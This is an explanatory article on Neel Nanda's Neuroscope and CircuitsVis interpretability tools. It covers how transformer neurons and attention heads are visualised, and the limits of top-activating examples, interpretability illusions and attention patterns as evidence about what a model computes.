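# Neuroscope and CircuitsVis: Neel Nanda's tools for looking inside language models

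## What are Neuroscope and CircuitsVis, and why did Nanda build them?

Neuroscope is a website that shows, for each neuron in a set of open language models, the twenty passages of text on which that neuron has its highest values. Neel Nanda, a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, launched it in January 2023. CircuitsVis is a software library that turns the numbers inside a language model into interactive pictures, such as a sentence with each word shaded by how strongly some part of the model responds to it. Its code repository, TransformerLensOrg's *CircuitsVis* (2022), dates from 5 November 2022 and credits Alan Cooney and Nanda, though the package data on ClickPy's *circuitsvis* page list only Cooney as author. CircuitsVis succeeded PySvelte, an earlier library from the AI company Anthropic. Neuroscope's data later went into Neuronpedia, a larger reference site that began in the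 summer of 2023, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how trained neural networks do what they do. In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, Nanda compared it to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer runs. Training produces a large set of numbers that perform a task well, but no written description of the method. It bothered Nanda that people had built programs that speak English at something like a human level, yet no one knew how to write such a program by hand. "This offends me greatly, and I would like to solve this!" he wrote in *Transformer Lens*, the opening page of the manual for TransformerLens, another of his tools. When he launched Neuroscope, he was working independently, mostly on teaching materials and software for a young field, and was about to join DeepMind.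 By 2025, when the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him for its podcast, he ran Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

### The parts of a transformer that the tools display

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Eiffel Tower" can become four tokens, including the spaces: " E", "iff", "el" and " Tower". Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers, or vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. In GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use heavily, the vector has 768 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens.

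Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones. For every position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all the earlier ones, and the weights add up to one. The table of these weights is the head's attention pattern. If A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, and x_j is the residual stream at position j, then

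output of the head at position i = Σ_j A_ij (x_j W_OV)

where W_OV is a matrix, fixed after training, that determines what the head copies once the weights have determined where it copies from. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, illustrates this with the induction head, a kind of head that continues repeated phrases. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once and the text now reaches "Harry" again, the head puts most of its weight on "Potter" and raises the score of "Potter" as the next token. In a drawing of the attention pattern this shows up as a bright square in the row for the second "Harry". In a printout of the raw numbers it is easy to miss: GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so a text of 100 tokens yields about 727,000 weights. CircuitsVis exists largely for pictures of this sort.

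The second part of a layer is the MLP layer (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token position at a time and cannot look at the others. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small. Each neuron has an input vector w_in and an output vector w_out, both as long as the residual stream. Writing r for the residual stream at the current position,

activation = Act(w_in · r)

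and the neuron then adds activation × w_out to the residual stream. The dot product w_in · r measures how far r points in the direction that the neuron responds to. Act is the activation function, a fixed curve that passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and flattens negative ones to nearly zero. The output of the whole MLP layer is the sum of what its neurons add. (The formula leaves out some rescaling and constant terms. It fits models with the common activation function GELU; in Neuroscope's other models, which use one named SoLU, a neuron's activation depends on its neighbours' values as well.)

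For example, suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, and let r = (1, 2, −1), w_in = (0.5, 1, 0.5) and w_out = (0, −1, 2). The dot product of r and w_in is 0.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 2, and GELU turns 2 into about 1.95. The neuron therefore adds 1.95 × (0, −1, 2), or roughly (0, −1.95, 3.91), and the residual stream becomes (1, 0.05, 2.91). On another token, with r = (1, −2, −1), the dot product is −2, GELU gives about −0.05, and the neuron adds almost nothing. Neuroscope ranks texts by the neuron's activation, which is GELU's output, about 1.95 on the first token and −0.05 on the second.

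### Features, and why a neuron may not match one

A researcher hopes to learn which feature such a number stands for. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally. Nanda's examples are that a text is Python code, that a token ends the phrase "Eiffel Tower", and that a number describes a group of people. He calls the notion fuzzy. The field's working hypothesis is that features correspond to directions in activation space, because a transformer mostly adds vectors and multiplies them by matrices, which makes directions easy to write to and read from.

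A model would be easiest to interpret if each neuron represented one feature. There is some reason to expect this, since GELU acts on each neuron separately but not on the individual coordinates of the residual stream. A neuron that responds to just one feature is called monosemantic. Many neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Nanda's example is a neuron that activates on pictures of dice and pictures of poets.

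*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a later paper on how to untangle such neurons, gives superposition as one hypothesised cause. Under this hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and feature A gives them the activations (2, 1) while feature B gives them (1, 2). Both neurons are polysemantic, but anyone who knew the two directions could still calculate from the activations how much of A and how much of B was present. Now suppose the model also represents a feature C as (1, 1). Activations of (3, 3) could then mean A and B together, or C at three times its usual strength, and there is no way to tell which from the activations alone. Superposition does the model little harm as long as the features are rare, because A and B will then seldom occur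 in the same place.

Nanda gave each neuron its own page on Neuroscope, though he doubted that the neuron was the right unit for studying language models. In the glossary, he wrote that the match between neurons and features mostly holds for InceptionV1, a much-studied image classifier, but is "at best only slightly true for transformers".

### The gap Nanda saw

Part of the explanation lies in how little anyone knew. Nanda launched Neuroscope alongside the last post of *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence in which he set out research questions for people new to the field. After an introduction come nine posts on separate areas, from toy models to reinforcement learning. He graded each problem from A, which a beginner might finish in a few days to two weeks, to D, an ambitious idea that still needed scoping. The ninth post concerns the features that language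 models learn, and its first problem is simply to look at random neurons on Neuroscope and then test one's guesses about them. (In July 2024 he added a note that the sequence was out of date, citing its silence on sparse autoencoders, the method in the paper above.)

He pointed out there that MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. In the usual design, if the residual stream has d numbers, the attention part of a layer has four d × d matrices, or 4d² weights, and the MLP part has two matrices connecting d numbers with 4d neurons, or 8d² weights. This count leaves out the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back. Researchers had studied MLP layers a fair amount in BERT, a Google model that fills in blanked-out words. They had done very little work on them in generative models, which write text one token after another, and least of all in large ones.

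*Softmax Linear Units* (2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced SoLU and that Nanda had worked on, included a first, rough survey of neurons in generative models. Early layers seemed to join tokens into words and phrases, middle layers to do something more conceptual, and late layers to break a chosen word back into the tokens needed to write it. Nanda likened the early neurons to sensory nerves and the late ones to motor nerves. But he thought this account had many gaps, and outsiders had no convenient way to check it.

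Researchers who studied image models did have such a way. OpenAI's *Microscope*, which went online in 2020, is a public collection of pictures for every significant neuron in eight vision models. Its makers gave three reasons for building it. First, opening a ready-made page took seconds, while drawing a neuron oneself was tedious and took minutes. They credited the faster access with helping them notice features that no one had predicted. Second, each page had its own address, so others could easily check a claim. Their example is the claim that neuron 447 in a certain layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector from the layer before, which readers can check by opening the pages for all three neurons. Third, sharing the pictures saved others from repeating the hundreds of hours of computing on graphics processors needed to make them.

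Neuroscope brings much the same arrangement to language, but it relies on real examples. Microscope includes synthetic images, which a program adjusts bit by bit until they activate a neuron as strongly as possible. This method requires small changes to the colour of a pixel, which have no equivalent for words, and researchers who tried to extend it to BERT mostly failed. Nanda instead ran each model over a large body of text and kept the passages that activated each neuron most strongly.

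### His reasons, and his warning

Nanda's first reason for this work was to learn which features language models contain. He saw neurons as a means of finding those features, so it did not matter much whether a neuron was polysemantic, as long as the researcher correctly identified the feature they found through it. A catalogue of such features would give people better intuitions about what models compute.

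He also wanted to find targets for later work. Someone who finds an interesting neuron can reverse engineer it, tracing through the weights how the model computes the feature and what it does with the result. For this work it matters whether the feature sits in one neuron, in a handful, or in a direction spread across the whole layer, because each case makes for quite a different project. A related aim was to learn how often neurons are monosemantic, whether a neuron that looks monosemantic at its highest activations stays so at moderate ones, and whether some neurons represent nothing and only clear out information that later layers no longer need.

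Nanda also liked browsing because it could surprise him. A researcher can instead start from a prediction, such as that the model must track whether it is inside a Python comment, and then search for a neuron or direction that does so. But that method finds only what the researcher thought to look for. It is hard to imagine anyone predicting neuron 456 in Nanda's one-layer SoLU model, which activates on "the" after "love" in what appear to be the comment sections of arts and crafts blogs.

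Finally, looking at neurons requires no code and little background, and Nanda thought it was a fun way for newcomers to begin.

Nanda described top-activating examples as a "somewhat unreliable but useful technique", and said he did not expect projects of this kind to reach the rigour of real reverse engineering. A consistent pattern in a neuron's examples is fairly good evidence that the model represents that feature and that the neuron responds strongly to it, but it does not establish that the neuron responds to nothing else. Neuroscope is therefore much better at showing that a feature exists somewhere in a model than at showing what a given neuron is for.

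### From a neuron's page to an experiment

To go further, a researcher has to run the model, which they can do with TransformerLens, Nanda's Python library for running language models while reading and editing their internal values. The library's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* begins by loading GPT-2 Small, one of more than forty open models that the library supports, and then caches all of its activations on a piece of text, producing a large store of numbers. CircuitsVis draws whatever numbers the researcher gives it, either in the notebook where the code runs or on a web page, and does no computing on the model itself.

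Suppose the passages on a neuron's Neuroscope page all mention forks. The neuron may respond to forks or to cutlery in general, and Nanda warns that it is easy to describe a neuron too narrowly or too broadly. To check, the researcher loads the same model in TransformerLens and runs it on sentences about forks, spoons and soup. The library returns the neuron's activation on every token. A CircuitsVis function takes the tokens and their activations and displays each sentence with every token shaded by its value. If "spoon" is shaded as darkly as "fork", then "forks" was too narrow a description.

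The neuron may also respond to "fork" at a dinner table but not to a fork in the road. An MLP layer processes each position separately, so information about the dinner table must have come through attention heads in the same layer or an earlier one. CircuitsVis can draw those heads' attention patterns on the sentence, and the researcher can look for heads that attend from "fork" to "plate" or "dinner". These heads are only candidates, because the pattern shows where a head gets information, not what it copies. To find out whether the model uses the neuron, the researcher goes back to TransformerLens, sets the neuron's activation to zero and measures whether the predictions get worse.

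## How does Neuroscope work, and how far can its examples be trusted?

To make the pages, Nanda split a large sample of text into sequences of 1,024 tokens and ran each model on all of them. Neuroscope ranks the sequences for each neuron by the neuron's highest activation on any single token. The neuron's page shows the top twenty sequences, with each token coloured by the neuron's activation on it. A sequence where the neuron reaches 7 once and otherwise stays at zero therefore ranks above one where it stays at 5 for a whole paragraph.

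GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons in its twelve layers, so a scan of 9 billion tokens produces about 330 trillion activations. Instead of storing them all, a program can keep only the twenty sequences with the highest peak activations so far for each neuron, and replace the weakest whenever a new sequence has a higher peak. But the resulting list contains almost nothing about how the neuron behaves on the rest of the text.

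Neuroscope covers 25 models, according to *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), a paper on a later tool that reuses Neuroscope's data. They include small models with the activation functions GELU and SoLU, four versions of GPT-2, and three models from Pythia, a family of open models made for research. The example text depends on each model's training data. It comes from OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages OpenAI used for GPT-2; the Pile, a large and varied public collection; or a mixture of filtered web text (C4) and Python code.

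| Text | Tokens scanned per model | Sequences of 1,024 tokens | Share that twenty sequences make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 9 billion | 8.8 million | 0.0002% |
| The Pile | 2 billion | 2.0 million | 0.001% |
| C4 and Python | 1.4 billion + 0.3 billion | 1.7 million | 0.001% |

The selection is even narrower when counted in tokens. Neuroscope picks each sequence for the one token that activates the neuron most, so on the Pile, 20 tokens out of 2 billion, or one in 100 million, determine what a neuron's page contains.

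### SoLU, and what it hides

Nanda thought SoLU models likely to have more interpretable neurons than GELU models, though harder ones to reverse engineer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed the function to encourage a model to give each feature its own neuron. If x_i is the input to neuron i, the number that the previous section wrote as w_in · r, then

SoLU(x)_i = x_i × exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

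The fraction is the softmax. It gives each neuron in the layer a positive share, and the shares add up to one, so a larger share for one neuron leaves less for the others. An input much larger than the rest gets most of the total. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This shrinks features that the model spreads over many neurons and mostly preserves those held in a single neuron.

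With SoLU alone, the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU to shift and rescale the layer's values to a standard average and spread. But the rescaling can also undo SoLU's shrinking. Ignoring its learned constants, LayerNorm turns both (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1).

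This matters for Neuroscope because Nanda defines a SoLU neuron's activation as the value before the LayerNorm, as Elhage and colleagues did. In the example, that value is 2 in one case and 0.2 in the other, even though the rest of the model receives the same numbers in both. A feature can therefore produce activations too small to reach any neuron's top twenty and still have its full effect on the model's output. Nanda was unsure that he had picked the right value, and thought the values after the LayerNorm or before the SoLU were also worth exploring.

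Elhage and colleagues tested whether SoLU made neurons easier to read, using a display much like Neuroscope's. They trained pairs of models, one ordinary and one with SoLU, at five sizes from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), and drew 60 random neurons from each model. Some of the authors judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. They typically spent one to two minutes looking at twenty snippets that strongly activated a neuron, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

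For models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in ordinary models to about 60% in SoLU models. At 64 layers it rose only from 33% to 42% (20 neurons to 25), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU may not account for the whole increase.

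These were Anthropic's own models, but if the figures hold even roughly for the models on Neuroscope, visitors should expect to find no quick answer on many of its pages. Neurons in large models may be even harder to interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first published in 2024, researchers inspected 50 random neurons and found that they typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

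### Reading a page: neuron 456

Neuron 456 of the one-layer SoLU model, which activates on "love the" in comments on craft blogs, is one of the neurons that are easy to interpret. A reader starts with the most strongly coloured token in each passage, here " the" (the space is part of the token), then looks at the word before it, and then at the kind of text around it.

In a GPT-style model, a neuron's activation at a position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The words saying what the commenter loves come later, so they cannot have activated the neuron, though they may help a human recognise the kind of website. Information about " love" must have reached the neuron through the layer's attention heads.

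The page is consistent with the neuron responding to "love the" anywhere, to "love the" as a compliment, or only to a compliment in a crafty setting. The twenty top examples cannot show which is right, because "love the" in a political speech might activate the neuron at 60% of its peak and still not appear on the page. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their own test. Their evaluators saw cases where the pattern was present but the neuron was inactive only if those cases happened to fall in the same snippet as a positive example. Neuroscope's sequences are long enough to contain some such cases. For instance, if the other uses of " the" in a passage have no colour, then " the" alone is not enough to activate the neuron.

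In a one-layer model, researchers can also check a neuron without using examples. No later layers process the neuron's output, so its effect on the next-token scores is proportional to its activation, apart from complications with LayerNorm. Multiplying its output vector w_out by the matrix that converts the residual stream into scores gives one number per token in the vocabulary, positive for tokens that the neuron makes more likely and negative for the others.

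Elhage and colleagues did this for a neuron that appeared to activate on base64, an encoding that turns data into long strings of letters and digits and often appears in web addresses. As expected, the neuron raised the scores of random-looking pieces of text in mixed upper and lower case and lowered those of common English words. The equivalent test for neuron 456 is whether it raises the scores of words for things that people praise on craft blogs.

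### Trying to prove the guess wrong

In models with more layers this shortcut mostly disappears, and the practical test is to write new text. Nanda published a tutorial on building an interactive Neuroscope, in which the user loads a model, types a passage and sees one chosen neuron's activation on each token. The default passage is a list of powers of ten. *Interactive Layerscope* extended the tool to show a whole layer at once, after its developers got stuck on which neuron to look at. Neuroscope's fixed pages can help with that choice by supplying a candidate neuron and a first guess about what it responds to, which the user can then test in the interactive version.

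Nanda advises trying to falsify the guess with texts such as the sentences about spoons and soup in the fork example. A neuron that seems to respond to romance novels may actually respond to fiction in general, if most of the fiction in the dataset was romance. Testing it on a few passages of detective fiction would reveal the mistake.

He gives an example of how a sensible-looking test can fall short. Suppose a neuron activates on the last token of "E|iff|el| Tower", where the bars separate tokens. The activation vanishes if the user deletes either "Eiffel" or "Tower", but doesn't change if they delete everything before the phrase. These results suggest an Eiffel Tower neuron, but deleting whole words can't show whether the neuron depends on every token in the phrase. The tokens "E", "iff" and " Tower" are enough to identify the phrase without "el", so the neuron may respond just as well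 to "E|iff|_| Tower" with anything in the gap.

Nanda concedes that the example is contrived and that few people would mind this particular error, but similar subtleties can hide larger ones. To catch such errors, he suggests replacing each token in turn with a random one to see which replacements matter, or cutting the text down to its last few tokens to find how short it can get before the activation drops. He also suggests inserting random tokens and swapping important words for synonyms or opposites.

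A small edit to the text can change how the model tokenises the rest of it. It is safer to split the text into tokens first, then edit the list and check that each item is still a single token.

Writing new text to test an explanation can quickly show that it is wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this with features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Neuronpedia described one feature as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description produced an activation of zero. Another feature's automatic description, "third-person singular verbs", also failed, because the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The description fit the examples, since "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, but it was far too broad.

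### Why the strongest examples can mislead

A guess can also fail because the strongest examples are unlike the rest. Suppose a neuron takes the value 8 when feature A is present and 3 when feature B is present. A occurs in one sequence in 10,000 and B in one in 100. Among 2 million sequences, about 200 will contain A and about 20,000 will contain B. The twenty examples on the neuron's page will all contain A, so the page will look consistent, even though B is the cause in about 99% of the sequences that activate the neuron.

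Garde and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron's behaviour on its top examples may not be representative of its behaviour in general, which limits their own tool. Elhage and colleagues had some direct evidence of this because they also collected examples at lower activations. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. At low activations, many more examples failed to fit this description after the LayerNorm than before it, as one would expect if the model used weak activations to represent other features. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but Elhage and colleagues thought the difference was too striking to be an artefact.

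"Softmax Linear Units" includes a warning added after publication. The researchers had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at its highest activations would usually have one meaning throughout, but further experiments made them less optimistic, at least when someone is trying to make the top activations look clean. SoLU was an attempt to produce cleaner neurons, so the rise from 35% to 60% is weak evidence that its neurons have single meanings, though it is still decent evidence that their strongest responses are easier to recognise.

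### The interpretability illusion

Elhage and colleagues also cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, who warned of "interpretability illusions" in BERT after comparing the same neuron's top examples across different datasets. One neuron seemed to have one clear meaning in each dataset, but a different one each time. Its top examples from trivia questions were sentences about song lyrics. Those from Wikipedia concerned historical events or began with dates, and those from books described someone taking objects out of a container. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear explanation and had little reason to doubt it.

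Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect for linear combinations of neurons, so looking at directions instead of single neurons does not by itself remove the problem. They traced it partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. They recommended testing any hypothesis on more than one dataset.

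Nanda's explanation resembles the example of A and B. Several features activate the neuron, some more strongly than others, and each dataset contains only some of them. The top examples show whichever feature in the dataset activates it most strongly. If a dataset lacks A, the top examples all show B, and the neuron seems to respond only to B.

Nanda's partial remedy is to search the kind of text that the model was trained on, as Neuroscope does. This keeps researchers from mistaking the habits of an odd dataset for those of the neuron. But Nanda thought the underlying problem was real, and a broad sample can even make it harder to notice. Pooling all the text puts A back at the top of every list and hides B, which a narrower dataset would have revealed.

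It may therefore be worth keeping a separate list of top examples for each kind of text. Nanda proposed an exercise based on this idea for his SoLU models trained on both web text and Python code. The task is to find neurons that appear to have a single meaning in web text and a different single meaning in code, and he offered to supply the two sets of top examples.

### Tests from 2026

More recent tests mostly concern sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons, but researchers describe those features from top-activating examples in much the same way. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tested how close such examples come to the real maximum. Its method generates text meant to activate a chosen direction, which earlier researchers had mostly failed to do for BERT. For 31% of the 512 features tested, the best of eight generated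 texts activated the feature more strongly than any example in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

So a corpus search can miss a feature's strongest triggers. This corpus was only 1/200 the size of Neuroscope's sample from the Pile, and searching more text would presumably have done better. The generator also failed on 11% of the features, where even its best text did not activate the feature at all.

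*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that a feature that looks interpretable on its top examples may fail to activate on a paraphrase with the same meaning. The autoencoders it tested keep only a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero, so a feature can be zeroed because others were slightly more active. The failures were concentrated in rare features. GELU neurons have no such cutoff, so the result may not apply to them. SoLU neurons are suppressed when others in the same layer are more active, though less abruptly, so paraphrases are a sensible test for them too.

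Researchers still use top examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) generates its explanations from the ten sentences that activate a feature most, though it repeats this on four corpora. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations, from the weakest to the strongest.

Another language model then predicts, from the written explanation alone, whether the feature activates on new excerpts. The feature does not activate on some of these excerpts, including harder cases that activate a similar feature. In the example of A and B, such a sample would almost certainly include B. Neuroscope's pages contain only the top twenty examples, so anyone who wants weaker ones has to run the model and collect them.

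## How does CircuitsVis work, and what do researchers use it for?

With CircuitsVis, a researcher can look at any text, not just the passages in Neuroscope's lists. Its design comes from Anthropic's *PySvelte*, a library meant to connect Python, which researchers use to train and study neural networks, with the web, which has the best tools for interactive graphics. With PySvelte, a developer wrote a visualization once as a web component, and colleagues who knew no web programming could then call it by name from Python. One component drew attention patterns.

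Anthropic published PySvelte without support and archived it on 23 December 2021. Many of its features required each user to write a configuration file, and it compiled components on the user's machine. Nanda kept a copy under his account, and an early version of the TransformerLens demo notebook lists that copy as a backup in case CircuitsVis isn't working.

In the current notebook, Nanda refers to "Alan Cooney's CircuitsVis library", and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, also credits Cooney alone. Cooney probably did most of the programming, though none of the credits separate his contributions from Nanda's. As of March 2025, TransformerLensOrg's repository had last been changed on 18 December 2024 and had 15 open issues. TransformerLens' tutorials still install the library.

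### From a Python call to a picture

The example in the repository is a single line of Python:

`colored_tokens(["My", "tokens"], [0.123, -0.226])`

The first list holds the tokens and the second holds one number for each. CircuitsVis displays the text "My tokens" with each token coloured by its number. The numbers could be a neuron's activations, as in the fork example, or the model's error at each position.

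Each picture is a component written in React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. The Python function only writes a short piece of HTML containing the data, an empty box, and an instruction to download the component's code from a public server. The notebook passes this HTML to the browser, which fetches the code and draws the picture in the box. The same HTML works on an ordinary web page, and web developers can also use the components without Python.

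This arrangement lets users skip PySvelte's compilation step. The browser holds all the data, so the picture stays interactive after the researcher shuts the model down. However, the browser normally needs an internet connection to fetch the code. The attention views are best for short prompts because long texts produce a lot of data. A single layer of GPT-2 Small produces 12.6 million attention weights for a text of 1,024 tokens.

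CircuitsVis has two main attention views. `attention_patterns` shows all the heads in a layer, each as a small grid. Hovering over a head or a token displays its weights, and clicking locks the selection. `attention_heads` takes a set of labelled patterns, so a researcher can compare heads from different layers side by side. The design of the *attention visualization* in mlxterp, a later library, is based on CircuitsVis. It has the same thumbnails and hovering, and a switch between what a token attends to and what attends to it.

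### Reading an attention pattern

An attention head computes its weights in two steps. It first multiplies the residual stream at each position by two matrices, to get a query (roughly, what this position is looking for) and a key (what this position offers). The score that position i gives to position j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. A softmax, as in SoLU, then turns the scores into weights:

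A_ij = exp(score_ij) / Σ_k exp(score_ik)

where k runs over position i and all the earlier ones.

Suppose the text is "The cat sat" and the head, at " sat", gives the three positions scores of 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing by this total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the two scores at " cat" happen to be equal, the whole pattern is:

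| Attending from | to "The" | to " cat" | to " sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1 | – | – |
| " cat" | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| " sat" | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

On screen, the bottom row has a strongly coloured square, a nearly blank one and a pale one. The upper right triangle is empty because tokens in GPT-2 cannot attend to later tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so the top left square always has full colour, whatever the head does.

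Each weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Without "The" in the text, the same scores of 0 and 1 would give weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and " sat" would appear to attend strongly to itself although that score had not changed. The weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful to the head. Nanda's tutorials usually add a special marker before the text, so the picture has one more row and column than the text has tokens. He notes that models treat the first position oddly.

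### The induction stripe

Some heads are easy to recognise by the shape of their attention patterns. A head that always attends to the previous token produces a line of coloured squares just below the main diagonal. An induction head, the kind that continues "Harry" with "Potter", produces a line further down when the text repeats.

In the sequence A B C D A B C D, the head at the second A attends to the token that followed the first A, which is B, three positions back. At the second B it attends to C, also three positions back, and so on. This produces a diagonal stripe three squares below the main diagonal. For a sequence of n tokens repeated once, the stripe lies n − 1 squares below the diagonal. A head that attended to the earlier copy of the token itself would produce a stripe n squares below.

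The induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about A into the position of B, the token after it. At the second A, the induction head can then use this information to attend to B.

Nanda shows this in the TransformerLens demo with random tokens, so that ordinary grammar and common phrases can't help the model. He generates ten sequences of 50 random tokens, repeats each one, and measures the average attention that each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads pays to the position 49 tokens back. Head 5 in layer 5 scores extremely high. He then runs a shorter sequence of 20 repeated tokens and draws that head's pattern with CircuitsVis, which shows the stripe 19 tokens back. Readers can use the picture to check that the high score comes from a real stripe.

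Students in AI for Humanity's *Exercise Class 5* measure how repetition affects a model's predictions. The average log probability of the correct next token rises from −6.289 in the first half of a repeated random sequence to −0.843 in the second, equivalent to probabilities of about 0.2% and 43%.

### What a pattern leaves out

In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, Nanda uses CircuitsVis as one step in investigating how a language model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with " Mary". Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Nanda looks for evidence of the same circuit using faster, less rigorous methods.

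Nanda first calculates how much each head's output directly raises the score of the right name relative to the wrong one. Only a few heads have much effect. Heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 raise the relative score considerably, while head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 lower it. He then draws the attention patterns of the three most helpful and the three most harmful heads. Both kinds attend from the last token to " Mary", so the pictures alone wouldn't reveal that some of these heads make " Mary" less likely.

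This is because a head's output is Σ_j A_ij (x_j W_OV), and the picture shows only A_ij. The missing part, x_j W_OV, is the information that the head moves. This vector may be long or short, and may raise or lower any given score. In the "The cat sat" example, suppose the vector from "The" has length 0.1 and the one from " cat" has length 10. The strongly coloured square then contributes a vector of length 0.067, and the nearly blank one contributes a vector of length 0.9.

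Nanda also warns that a bright square shows only which position a head reads from, and by the later layers that position may hold information that has little to do with its token. For example, the position of a full stop may hold a summary of its sentence, so a head that attends to full stops may be reading those summaries rather than information about punctuation.

Researchers have to intervene to find out what matters. In the main demo, Nanda zeroes the values that one head in layer 0 passes on, and the model's loss on a sentence rises from 3.999 to 5.453. In an early version of the notebook the second figure is 4.117, and the text names head 7 while the code changes head 8, so the exact size of the increase means little. The edit doesn't change the head's attention weights, so a CircuitsVis picture of that head would look the same before and after.

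For the names task, Nanda uses activation patching. He runs the model on the original sentence and on a corrupted one in which Mary gives the bag, so that the right answer becomes " John". He then repeats the corrupted run, but replaces one activation with its value from the original run. The effect is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

where each term is the score of " Mary" minus the score of " John", averaged over eight such prompts with the names changed to match. The original value is 3.55 and the corrupted value −3.55, so a patch that brings the difference to zero has a recovery of 0.5. Patching the residual stream at the second occurrence of the name restores almost the whole difference in early layers. From layers 7 and 8 onwards the important position is the last token, because heads there have moved the information across. This confirms where the model keeps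 the information, though patching alone doesn't show how the heads connect.

### HeadVis: one head over many texts

Even careful conclusions about one prompt may not apply to others. *AttentionViz* (2023) describes this as a general weakness of attention displays, including those that compare several models. The analyst still has to check inputs one at a time to see whether a pattern holds.

Anthropic's HeadVis, released on 4 May 2026, starts from a dataset. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (*HeadVis*, 2026) wanted to do for attention heads what pages of top-activating examples had done for neurons and features. A user picks a head from a scatter plot of measurements such as the induction score. HeadVis then shows texts on which the head is active, with each token coloured by the largest weight it gives to any other position. Anthropic's *headvis* code repository includes a step that samples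 texts from ten bands, from the strongest activity to the weakest, whereas Neuroscope lists only the top twenty texts.

HeadVis can also break a score down into features, using a sparse dictionary like those that autoencoders learn. If f_a(i) is the strength of feature a at position i, and d_a is its direction, then, apart from scaling and the dictionary's errors,

score_ij ≈ Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (d_a W_QK d_b)

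where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term says how much one feature at the attending position, paired with one feature at the attended position, adds to the score.

Luger and colleagues used this on a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that looked like an induction head but attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" had not appeared earlier. The largest term paired an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head was matching rhymes. It copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

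In earlier work, another head had seemed to measure the width of a line of text. Across the dataset, it also linked the two tokens of years such as 1776 ("1" and "776") and the pieces of long words. Luger and colleagues plotted the head's internal vectors along the directions in which they varied most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters. When they then tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not seen in the examples or the feature terms.

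They were less sure about a head known for picking answers to multiple-choice questions. None of its top examples contained such a question. The head seemed to find whatever content the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat, whether in quizzes, dialogue or other text. Their best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they had examined only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test.

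The last case supports Nanda's warning about positions. One head usually attended to items that did not belong together. In 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a", with a weight of 0.87. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia cut the weight to 0.08. The attention pattern alone could not have revealed that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity into the position of "a".

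These tests mostly change the text or examine the weights, so they show more about what a head attends to than about how much the model's output depends on it. Luger and colleagues also studied one pair of positions at a time. They acknowledge that this misses competition between positions, such as the competition that changed the weights when "The" disappeared from the example above.

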